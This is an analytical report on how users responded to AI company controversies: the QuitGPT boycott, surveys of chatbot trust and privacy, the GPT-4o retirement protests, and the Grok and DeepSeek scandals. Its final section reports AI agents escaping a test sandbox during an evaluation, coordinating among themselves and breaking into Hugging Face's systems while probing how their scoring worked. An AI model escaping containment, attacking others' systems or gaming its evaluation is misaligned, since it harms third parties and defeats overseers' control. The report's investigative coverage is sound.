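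He also argues that OpenAI is fragile because it was on course to lose $14 billion in 2026 and its investors watch subscriber numbers closely. Investors may well watch those numbers, but they kept investing, and OpenAI's next funding round raised $122 billion. They had probably promised some of that money before the backlash, since OpenAI had announced new funding on the day of the Pentagon agreement. A stock market listing would make the company more vulnerable, because bad publicity could then move its share price, as it did for the companies King studied.

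Staff may be easier to influence than investors. OpenAI depends on a few thousand skilled people whom its rivals would gladly hire. The organisers say many tech workers have thanked them and talked of leaving their jobs. This is weak evidence because it comes from the campaign itself, but employees had already shown they cared by signing the letter supporting Anthropic's position.

One objection to the boycott is that most users pay nothing, so a free user who leaves might even save OpenAI the money it spends on computing power to answer them. This was close to true in early 2026, when OpenAI's advertising test was bringing in about $100 million a year, or roughly 12 cents for each of some 850 million free users. But free users sometimes become subscribers, and OpenAI has shown many more ads since then. Bregman adds that free users' conversations "still feed the machine".

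Losing a large customer can hurt OpenAI far more than losing an individual subscriber. According to the organisers, a supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year. That is about as much as 4,200 individual subscriptions.

OpenAI's rivals also work for the military. Hunterbrook's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* reports that Google's Gemini was on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, before ChatGPT was. This matters less to someone who accepted military customers but wanted the firm limits Anthropic had insisted on. Google is also awkward for the campaign because it was both one of Galloway's ten companies and one of QuitGPT's suggested alternatives.

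The strongest objection to the boycott is that it would barely reduce OpenAI's revenue. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto imagines ten million users leaving, four times the campaign's claim at the time. If 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month, or 0.4% of the revenue it was aiming for in 2026. He calls the boycott a rounding error. That is a fair forecast of the financial effect, but a boycott that works through publicity doesn't need to reduce revenue much. MediaPost's columnist cancelled a subscription expecting almost no financial effect, and thought of it as "part of a PR problem".

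In September, *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) called on people to give up chatbots altogether, which QuitGPT never did. It argued that the leading developers are knowingly building something dangerous and have no serious plan for its risks. This call matches the public's fears about AI much better than QuitGPT's first list of complaints did, but it is also far harder to follow because it leaves people with no chatbot to switch to.

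### What OpenAI did

OpenAI had not publicly responded to the campaign when TechRadar wrote about it in February. Its only relevant concession came on 2 March, when it added surveillance limits to the Pentagon contract and Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement. The organisers list his admission among their achievements but give some of the credit to pressure from employees.

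Given the timing, the campaign deserves at most part of the credit for OpenAI's concession. By 1 March it was claiming 1.5 million participants, and deletions of ChatGPT had jumped, so OpenAI could see that customers were angry. But the demonstration at OpenAI's headquarters took place the day after the concession, and Bregman's essay first appeared in *The Guardian* two days after it. OpenAI also faced heavy press coverage of the Pentagon agreement and objections from its own staff. QuitGPT had campaigned for weeks before the agreement without winning a concession.

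OpenAI's response fits King's finding about publicity. The company made a small concession on the issue that filled the news, tightening the wording of a contract that it kept. The boycott had started over political donations, but the organisers had still not won the commitment they wanted on that issue when they spoke to Psst.org that spring.

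## What users weigh when choosing a chatbot, and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

QuitGPT asked people to judge a chatbot by the politics of the company behind it. Researchers who study how people choose chatbots have mostly asked about other things, such as answer quality, price and the handling of personal data. Users also get angry when a product they like changes, as they did when OpenAI withdrew the ChatGPT model GPT-4o.

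### Main chatbots and what people use them for

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults in June 2026, more than three months after OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. Zou works for Profound, which published the results as its own research. Zou recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer research surveys, and kept only those who had used an AI chatbot in the past month.

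Zou then weighted the answers so that the sample matched American AI users in age and education. Zou estimated the number of users in each age and education group by multiplying the number of adults in the group, from census data, by the share who use AI, based on Pew's surveys. Weighting to all adults instead would have lowered ChatGPT's share as main chatbot from 58% to 52% and raised Gemini's from 25% to 31%.

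| Chatbot | Had heard of it | Used it in the past month | Used it for most tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemini | 95.8% | 77.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude | 79.4% | 34.1% | 7.0% |
| Copilot | 78.7% | 35.0% | 4.1% |
| Grok | 68.5% | 19.9% | 1.8% |
| Meta AI | 77.4% | 20.5% | 0.6% |

Zou's respondents seem unusually keen on AI, and weighting a sample by age and education doesn't correct for that. In February, Pew Research Center figures implied that about 12% of chatbot users had ever tried Claude and about 49% had tried Gemini. Claude's growth in the spring explains some of the difference between those figures and Zou's, but Gemini's share of app users was flat from January to April. A quarter of Zou's ChatGPT users also paid for it themselves. If that were true of everyone who has used ChatGPT, about 11% of adults would be subscribers, but in Moore's card data, subscribers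 to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude combined made up 4.5% of consumers.

The 58% also measures use rather than preference. YouGov (2026) found that 33.7% of recent AI users in the US named ChatGPT as the tool they most liked or preferred using. Some people probably use ChatGPT for most things without liking it best.

Zou asked which chatbot people mainly used for each of six kinds of task. For coding, 33% named Claude, compared with 39% for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. Copilot's share was about twice as high for work as for personal tasks. Four in five people had tried a second chatbot, but only about 43% regularly used different chatbots for different tasks.

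### Do people trust what they use, or use what they trust?

Zou asked people to rank chatbot companies by trustworthiness, and Claude came out ahead. Among the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher. Claude beat Gemini by 66% to 34%, and ChatGPT beat Gemini by 60% to 40%.

According to the study's abstract, these are the views of people who use both chatbots, but according to its method section, they are the views of people who ranked both. These groups can't be identical, because at least 63% of the sample, or about 1,260 people, had used both ChatGPT and Gemini in the past month, but only 1,081 ranked both. The comparison with ChatGPT also leaves out most of the people who had heard of Claude. Someone who ranked ChatGPT but not Claude did not count in ChatGPT's favour.

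Zou's main conclusion is that users' trust in Claude comes more from using it than from its reputation. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% put it in their top three for trust, compared with 76% of its users. That 35-point gap was the largest for any chatbot; ChatGPT's was 24 points, with 54% of non-users and 78% of users. Since the two chatbots' users trusted them about equally, Claude's gap was larger because fewer non-users ranked it highly. After months of publicity about Anthropic's refusal, Claude ranked below both ChatGPT and Gemini (60%) among non-users, though there is no earlier survey to show whether its standing had improved.

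The same gap would appear if people chose chatbots they already trusted. The survey implies that about 430 of every 1,000 people who know Claude use it. About 327 of those users put it in their top three, as did 234 of the 570 non-users. If using Claude never changed whether anyone trusted it, then 58% of the people who trusted it took it up (327 of 561), against 23% of the rest (103 of 439). People who trusted Claude would only have to be two and a half times as likely as the rest to use it, which is plausible.

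People who tried Claude and disliked it would widen the gap further, because they counted as non-users after a month without using it. Zou acknowledges that a survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations, so "trust is earned through use" is only a plausible guess until someone runs an experiment. The experiment could give a random group free access to Claude and ask everyone about trust before and after.

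### What people would pay for privacy

To find out what privacy is worth to users, Zou had each person make six choices between two invented subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price and in whether people at the company read conversations, whether the company trained its AI on them, and whether answers included sponsored content. Zou modelled the appeal of a plan, U, as

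U = b₁ × human review + b₂ × training + b₃ × sponsored answers + b₄ × price + ε

where ε stands for everything else that affects the choice. Dividing b₁ by b₄ gives the monthly discount that would make up for human review. On average, each extra dollar cut a plan's chance of being chosen by about 1 percentage point and human review cut it by 11.6 points, so human review was about as off-putting as an extra $11.20 a month. Sponsored answers came to $6.46 and training to $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, avoiding human review was worth $15.24.

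Nobody had to pay these amounts, and only 18% of the sample had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Price was the main reason for 38% of the choices, more than any privacy feature. Still, the value people put on avoiding sponsored answers makes it more likely that OpenAI's advertising drove some users away in the spring.

More than 80% of people were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their chatbot's developer trained on them. Zou concludes that knowledge, not concern, determines whether people protect themselves. Out of five protective measures, such as temporary chats, people who knew the policy used an average of 0.34 more than people who didn't. But concern also seems to matter, even if it often doesn't lead people to act. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with 0.17 more measures, which implies a difference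 of about 0.67 between the most and least concerned people, twice the difference for knowledge. Protecting oneself may also lead to knowledge, because someone who goes into the settings to turn training off learns the policy by doing so.

### Why people adopt a chatbot, and what they complain about

For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked people why they had adopted each chatbot. They collected 388 responses in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks, and about four in five participants used AI daily. Smaller groups rated the reasons, including 139 ChatGPT users and 45 Claude users.

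ChatGPT's users rated its interface highest in importance (4.06 out of 5). Claude's users put suitability for work first (3.84), just ahead of answer quality (3.80), and DeepSeek's put word of mouth first (4.02). The top reason for Grok's users was its policy on what it will and won't discuss (3.69). None of the nine reasons in the survey was about a company's ethics or politics, so the survey could not show whether a company's conduct mattered to users.

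People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 for people who had started with another chatbot. Awan and colleagues suggest that a first chatbot sets expectations for later ones. If so, someone who tries Claude in protest will tend to judge it by how closely it resembles ChatGPT. The difference may also arise because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it left before the survey, while some who started elsewhere kept their first chatbot and used ChatGPT only occasionally.

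*What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) used software to sort 17,012 English-language app-store reviews of six chatbots. Claude did worst, with 47.7% of its reviews classed as negative, compared with 30.9% of ChatGPT's and 25.3% of Copilot's.

Claude's reviews date from March to May 2026, just after the Pentagon dispute, when the app was gaining users quickly. Of the specific complaints the study tracked, the most common was about signing in, especially Anthropic's demand for a phone number, followed by message limits. Negative reviews about these two problems made up 11.5% of all Claude's reviews, or about a quarter of its negative ones.

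The authors dropped reviews of fewer than ten words, which were disproportionately positive, so 47.7% is probably too high for Claude's reviewers as a whole. But cleaning the data removed a larger share of ChatGPT's reviews than of Claude's, so it probably didn't create the gap between the two. The two sets of reviews also cover different periods, since all of ChatGPT's are from May.

These reviews don't contradict Claude's high trust ranking, because a person who gives up at the phone-number screen can leave a one-star review without ever using Claude. Some of these reviewers may have wanted to reward Anthropic. The study does little to identify reviews about the company's conduct, because its software missed every review that human readers had labelled as being about trust.

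### How OpenAI removed GPT-4o twice

A model is the AI system that writes a chatbot's answers, and a developer can replace it without renaming the app. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from May 2024, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Its warm style could become flattery, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew one update because it made the model too agreeable.

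On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts that thousands of people protested within hours. Many wrote about losing a friend, and others said their work had suffered. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) records similar comments in Japanese.

Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the withdrawal of GPT-4o within 24 hours because paying customers asked for it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the model returned only for paying subscribers, who had to select it themselves. In late September, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the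 user had chosen.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It argued that its newer models now offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Outside developers could still build GPT-4o into their own products, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users protested a second time, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributed partly to the newer model's colder personality, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

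The 0.1% figure understates demand, because most users could not choose GPT-4o. OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users and 50 million consumer subscribers that February. If the percentage refers to weekly users, up to 900,000 people a day were choosing the model, equal to nearly 2% of subscribers. That is still far fewer than were using it in August 2025, when OpenAI removed it while it was the default for most people. The smaller number and the two weeks' notice probably made it easier for the company to keep to its decision.

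### What the Keep4o protesters wrote

Lai studied the first protest, known as #keep4o, by collecting 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. The posts came from just 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and checked it against ten categories. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described practical dependence on it, and 6% did both. Most posts fitted none of the categories. The published definition of practical dependence includes one-sided emotional bonds, so fewer than 13% of posts may have been about work.

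Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private disappointment into a collective protest. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 52% did. The evidence is weak, as Lai partly acknowledges. Someone who writes that a change was forced on them is already complaining about their rights, so the two kinds of language would tend to appear together whatever caused the protest.

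Few people wrote about moving to another chatbot, though Lai gives no count. One user wondered whether it was time to get used to Gemini, and another warned OpenAI's chief executive that he was losing users' trust forever. Lai attributes the scarcity of such posts to how people understood their companions. To one user, a companion called Rui was no longer Rui without GPT-4o, so there was no companion to move to another service. But when the companion app Soulmate closed, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services. Lai adds that leaving was hard for people who relied on ChatGPT for work or study.

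A simpler explanation is that people used the hashtag to ask OpenAI to keep a model, so it attracted those who wanted to stay. Someone who had already moved to Claude had little reason to post. Neither Lai's study nor Wu's measured how many people left.

Wu studied a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, using 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts by theme. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. The largest theme, at 15.3%, was OpenAI's response to the protest and whether users could trust the company. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said nothing else was an equal replacement.

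Wu had only begun to check this sorting. Five AI models and one person had re-examined the reasons given in 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement, but nobody had yet checked the themes or demands this way. Still, leaving would be a major subject only if the 2.3% figure were badly wrong.

### How quickly the anger faded

On Reddit, much of the anger had faded by the end of 2025. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities up to December 2025 and compared posts from before and after each model's release. After GPT-5 appeared, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5, the worst reception of any OpenAI release in the study. Complaints about forced upgrades, removed features and worse performance rose sharply.

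OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November, and complaints about removed features then fell. Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe this as a partial recovery in which people were less angry but not enthusiastic. The new model may have helped, but OpenAI had also restored GPT-4o for paying users in August, and people may have tired of the argument. The study compares whole periods around each release, so it can't show which week the anger began to fade.

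Wu found that posts on X under the hashtag peaked around the final retirement in February 2026, six months after the first removal. Each account posted about ten times on average over the whole period. Most people's anger seems to have passed within months, while a small group kept campaigning for as long as the model was under threat.

The number of angry posts about a chatbot is a poor guide to how many people stop using it. Between late 2022 and late 2025, the share of Reddit posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27% to 46%, while ChatGPT, new at the start of that period, grew to about 800 million weekly users. The largest rise in the negative share after any release, 16 points, followed DeepSeek's R1 model, largely because so many people wanted to use it that they couldn't get access. The negative share for Anthropic fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% two years later, so its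 standing on Reddit was improving well before the Pentagon dispute. Its best-received release was the wide release of its coding tool.

### A changed product or a company's conduct

One way to tell the two kinds of anger apart is whether restoring the old product would end them. Bringing back GPT-4o would have satisfied someone who missed its style, but no model, however good, would have satisfied someone who objected to Greg Brockman's donation to MAGA Inc.

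Many Keep4o posts fall between these cases. In Wu's data, 27,560 posts made a specific demand, and 58% of those did not ask for access to GPT-4o. The most common demand, in 46%, was for OpenAI to explain its decisions and be accountable for them. A complaint about a product had become an objection to how the company treated its customers. Remarks by staff made this worse. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model", meaning one that did not behave as it should, and hoped it would die soon.

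These protesters were still mostly defending something they used themselves, unlike people who left ChatGPT over the Pentagon agreement.

Some Keep4o supporters were angry about safety measures. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, and the company sent some sensitive conversations to other models for safety reasons. In about 21% of the posts with demands, users opposed this kind of interference with the model's behaviour. A developer can therefore lose users by being more cautious, and a poll that finds broad support for AI safety won't show which precautions will annoy the people they affect.

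OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks before the Pentagon agreement, so some people who cancelled that month may have been angry about both. But too few people used GPT-4o to explain the change in either app's audience. If all of them, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, had left, ChatGPT's audience would barely have shrunk. If they had all moved to Claude, whose mobile audience was about a sixtieth of ChatGPT's by Lee's estimate, Claude's audience would have grown by about 6% in a month when its share of daily users more than doubled.

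## Grok and DeepSeek during scandals and security warnings

GPT-4o's admirers protested because OpenAI took the model away. Most Grok and DeepSeek users, by contrast, could keep using the product, but regulators, journalists and governments gave them reasons to stop. In the United States, Grok's audience grew during its worst scandal, while DeepSeek's shrank to about 1% of daily chatbot users.

### Two Grok scandals in six months

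On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X, Elon Musk's social network, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the posts and four days later apologised, blaming a code change that had led Grok to imitate extremist posts by X users. Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* still used the name after SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI and filed to sell shares to the public in 2026.

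The second scandal began in the last week of December 2025. X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it posted pictures of them nearly naked without their consent. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from that week. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, said Grok had also produced sexualised images of children.

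Tools for making such pictures already existed. But online harassment experts considered the spread on X unique because it was so large and public, according to a news report in a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record (2026).

X first put the responsibility on users, warning that it would punish anyone who made illegal content with Grok, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). AP News' *Musk’s Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash* (2026) reported that Grok was restricting image generation by 9 January. xAI also said in January that it had blocked requests for sexualised images of real people, according to Satter, Wang and Dastin.

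Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Three days later it welcomed X's new measures but kept the investigation open. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Musk accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech. According to Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, the regulator had not yet issued a notice of contravention to X or xAI when it answered a request for information that winter. It was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation in October.

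### What happened to Grok's audience

Apptopia's estimates of Grok's share of daily chatbot users in the United States cover the months after both scandals.

| Month | Grok's US share | Events |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 12% | The month after the "MechaHitler" posts |
| September 2025 | 8% | No new scandal |
| December 2025 | 12.0% | Sexualised images start to spread |
| January 2026 | 15.2% | The scandal peaks and X adds restrictions |
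| February 2026 | 15.3% | Ireland's data regulator opens an investigation |
| March 2026 | 13.5% | Claude's share jumps |

The July scandal is hard to study because xAI released a new model, Grok 4, within a day or two of it, late on 9 July. Appfigures estimated that Grok earned $99,000 on iPhones the day before the launch and $419,000 on 11 July, according to *Grok's AI companions drove downloads, but its latest model is the one making money* (2025). xAI introduced a $300-a-month plan with Grok 4, and fewer than 1,100 buyers could account for the whole increase. That month xAI also introduced the companions in the article's title, which are animated characters that flirt with users.

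Grok's share then fell by a third between August and September. The drop is unlikely to be a delayed reaction to the July posts, because ChatGPT also lost about 5 points that month, when Google's new image editor was attracting people to Gemini. Apptopia may also have changed its method, as it apparently did early in 2026.

Grok grew much faster during the image scandal. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that its daily downloads rose from around 500,000 in late December to nearly 1 million in early January. Grok gained 3.2 points of US share in January, compared with an average of 1.3 points a month between September and December. Appfigures' *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year* notes that January was a strong month for AI apps in general, but a general rise can't explain why Grok's share increased.

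The burst was short. Social Media Today cites AppMagic's estimate of more than 20 million Grok downloads in January. If the total was close to 20 million, the average was about 650,000 a day, so the rate of early January can't have lasted all month. Similarweb's estimate was lower, at about 16 million, according to Aigazine's *Grok AI sees 29% user surge and 43% download jump in January*. By March, Grok's share was 13.5%, close to the 13.3% it would have reached with one more month of growth at the autumn rate.

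The March drop in share also overstates Grok's loss of users, because the whole market grew that month. Apptopia's estimates imply that Grok lost only about 7% of its daily users.

SpaceX's own figures also show growth, from about 89 million monthly users of Grok's features at the end of 2025 to 117 million on 31 March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March*. These figures apparently include people who used Grok inside X, where the scandal took place, and whom the app estimates leave out. But SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) counts anyone who used Grok at least once in 30 days, and SpaceX published the figures in a document meant to attract investors.

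### Attention, indifference or the link to X

Some people may have installed Grok because they wanted to make the images. Social Media Today suggests that interest shrank after X limited some functions to paying users, and AppMagic estimated 8.3 million downloads in April, nearly 60% fewer than in January. The drop is consistent with that explanation, but Grok's share held steady in February, after the restrictions. News coverage could also have attracted people who had no interest in such images but hadn't thought of trying Grok before, and download figures can't distinguish the two groups.

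Grok's existing users may also have minded the scandals less than other people did. The app offers a "Spicy" mode for sexual images and video and an "Unhinged" voice mode, and SpaceX warned investors that both could cause regulatory trouble and damage its reputation. People who want those features have already accepted looser rules than those of other chatbots. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, Grok's users rated its policy on what it will discuss as their main reason for adopting it.

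Men made up 82% of Grok's weekly US users in the six months before Kantrowitz's article, while most of the people in the images were women. The gender split alone doesn't show that Grok's users didn't care because they weren't the victims, since men also made up 77.8% of Claude's users, who aren't generally seen as indifferent to harm.

Satisfaction surveys don't settle the matter either. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* describes YouGov data collected in Britain between March and July 2026. Grok's net score was −4.7 among former users and about 58 among current users, a gap of 62.4 points. This gap isn't clear evidence that a scandal divided Grok's users, because people who dislike a chatbot usually stop using it, whatever their reason, and ChatGPT's gap was slightly wider, at 63.7 points.

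Grok's link to X gave it a huge potential audience but explains only part of its growth. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* estimates that the share of X's US users who also used Grok rose from 2% to 5% over three quarters, while the share of Grok's users who also used X fell from 63% to 46%. For every 1,000 X users, Grok therefore went from about 32 users (20 ÷ 0.63) to 109 (50 ÷ 0.46). Of the 77 added, 30 used X and 47 did not. These numbers are approximate because the percentages are rounded, but most of the new users apparently came from outside X's app.

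Newspapers widely covered the images and the reaction to them, which could still have made Grok famous among people who never use X.

The timing shows that the image scandal did not cause a large, immediate loss of American users. New users could have hidden a smaller loss, though, and the timing doesn't show how quickly Grok would have grown without the scandal. US churn, the share of users who leave, fell from 45% in the spring of 2025 to 36% in early 2026, perhaps because the app had improved.

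### DeepSeek's sudden success and the warnings

DeepSeek faced warnings about what might happen to users' data while its app was at the top of the charts. The app first led the US chart of free iPhone apps on 26 January 2025, according to GuruFocus' *DeepSeek AI Tops App Downloads, Surpasses ChatGPT but Faces Global Scrutiny*. DeepSeek claimed to rival OpenAI's technology at a fraction of the cost. News of how little it had spent cut nearly $1 trillion from the value of US shares, according to Lee (2025) in *MMM*.

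Sensor Tower estimated that DeepSeek's app had 16 million downloads in its first 18 days, while ChatGPT's had 9 million in its first 18 days. The comparison favors DeepSeek because OpenAI launched the ChatGPT app only on iPhones and at first only in the United States.

DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data on servers in China, which raised fears that the Chinese government could obtain their conversations. According to Nover's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*, the country's privacy regulator complained that the app "lacked transparency about third-party data transfers" and might collect too much personal information. Nover adds that it was unclear whether the third party was the Chinese government.

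DeepSeek's chatbot also refused to discuss some subjects that are politically sensitive in China. *R1dacted* (2025) investigated this censorship in R1, the model behind DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek had published R1 for anyone to download and run, so a user who feared having their data stored on Chinese servers could use it through an American company instead, but might still encounter the censorship. That user would no longer be counted in DeepSeek's app figures, despite still using its model.

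Governments reacted within days, though most of their measures left the public free to use DeepSeek.

| Measure | Where | Who could still use DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on official devices or in state agencies | Australia, Taiwan | The general public |
| Ban chosen by an employer | Australia Post and the broadcaster ABC | Staff on their own devices |
| Removal from app stores | Italy, South Korea | People who already had the app |
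| Proposed ban on government devices | United States | The general public |

Government bans on DeepSeek can be hard to distinguish from companies' own decisions. ANSA's *DeepSeek disappears from Italy Google and Apple app stores* (2025) quotes the head of Italy's privacy regulator, who didn't know whether his inquiry had caused the app's removal on 29 January. Fortune (2025) reports that Italy later blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data. PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) reports that DeepSeek agreed to pause downloads there in mid-February while it worked on its privacy protections. Tech.co's *Which Countries Have Banned DeepSeek Already?* explains that Australia Post and the ABC chose to follow the Australian government's ban, though they didn't have to.

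People kept downloading DeepSeek after the first warnings. It still led the US App Store on 3 February, when Taiwan announced its ban and several European regulators were already asking questions. Many new users that week were evidently more curious than cautious, if they had heard the warnings at all.

### Why Americans stopped using DeepSeek

Apptopia estimated that DeepSeek had about 1% of daily chatbot users in the United States in March 2026. Its daily users had fallen to 114,000, from 179,000 in September. Apptopia also estimated that the market grew by 22% over those six months, which implies that DeepSeek's share in September was about 2%. If DeepSeek had kept all 179,000 users, its share would still have fallen to about 1.6%. Growth elsewhere in the market therefore accounts for roughly two-fifths of the decline in share, and DeepSeek's loss of users accounts for the rest.

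These losses came at least seven months after the main warnings, so they can't have been an immediate reaction. The most alarmed users had probably left by September, and the remaining users had stayed through months of bad publicity about China. Security fears could still have driven users away gradually, for example as more employers blocked the app.

Better rivals more easily explain a gradual decline. DeepSeek's R1 was free, worked through problems step by step and showed its reasoning. OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January 2025, five days after DeepSeek reached first place. Gemini, Grok and Claude all improved over the following year, so people who had installed DeepSeek because it was free and capable had several similar chatbots to choose from.

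Novelty also helps explain how high DeepSeek rose. The DeepSeek users surveyed by Awan and colleagues said they adopted it mainly because of word of mouth, and an app that spreads this way loses new users when people start talking about something else. Many newcomers also couldn't get the service to work, judging by the flood of Reddit complaints after R1's release, which were largely about access. People who gave up after repeated failures had a reason to delete the app regardless of any security warning.

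Fear of Chinese data storage should have reduced use of DeepSeek's own app more than use of R1 on American servers, while better rivals should have reduced both. If the novelty wore off, most of the users who left should have done so within weeks of installing the app. Apptopia's two totals, for September and March, are too few to test these explanations, but their timing fits rivals and novelty better than a sudden security scare. Without a survey of people who left, it would be wrong to count DeepSeek's decline as a consumer boycott.

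### What a ban can reveal about choice

When an app store removes an app, downloads there stop regardless of what people think of it, so Italy's and South Korea's download figures during the restrictions don't measure consumers' opinions. The US figures are a better guide to opinion because ordinary Americans could install both apps throughout. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, which could have reduced its worldwide audience but not its American one. Even so, Similarweb's estimate of Grok's monthly app users rose from about 47 million to 60 million that month.

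People also get around bans. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, and *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of AI's effects on software development, used other countries for comparison. Google searches for "VPN", a tool that can make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply in Italy during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. This matters for measurement. If a share c of users get around a ban and it has no effect on them, then

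measured effect = (1 − c) × effect on people who lost access

In a hypothetical example, if a ban cut the work of people who lost access by 10%, but 30% of users got around it, the measured fall across all users would be only 7%, even though nobody's need for the product had changed.

Neither Grok nor DeepSeek has a comparable control group of American users who missed the news. People across the country heard about Grok undressing people in photographs in the same weeks, as they had about DeepSeek's Chinese servers a year earlier.

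Researchers could better study fear of DeepSeek in South Korea, where people who already had the app could keep using it but the privacy regulator advised them to be careful and not to enter personal information. Researchers could compare the change in how often these people opened DeepSeek after the warning with the change among people in Japan or Taiwan who had installed it in the same week. Both groups would have had as much time to lose interest or try rival apps, so a sharper fall in South Korea would suggest that the warning reduced use.

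## Safety incidents of 2026 and the size of the user response

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's computers without any human telling them to. This was much closer to the loss of control people tell pollsters they fear than Grok's image scandal, which was about abuse by users, or the warnings about DeepSeek, which were mostly about data stored in China. OpenAI also makes the most popular chatbot, so if safety failures drive users away, this incident should have done so.

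### What the agents did

In early July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They got out on 8 July, and from 11 to 13 July they took over parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. They downloaded four private code repositories, among other things, according to OpenAI's technical report. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, also took part.

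METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI first said the models were looking for the answers to their test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, on the assumption that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. That assumption was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating.

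METR's access was unusually good but limited. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though METR says the text notes any important removal. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models. It also admits that some of its drafting was influenced by a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

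### Five weeks of disclosure

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident".

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. A security alert on 27 June led staff to find the same kind of activity, but the person on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

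Industry insiders pressed OpenAI for more detail. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, one of the company's founders, who wanted a detailed transcript. On 28 July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement, disclosing that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services.

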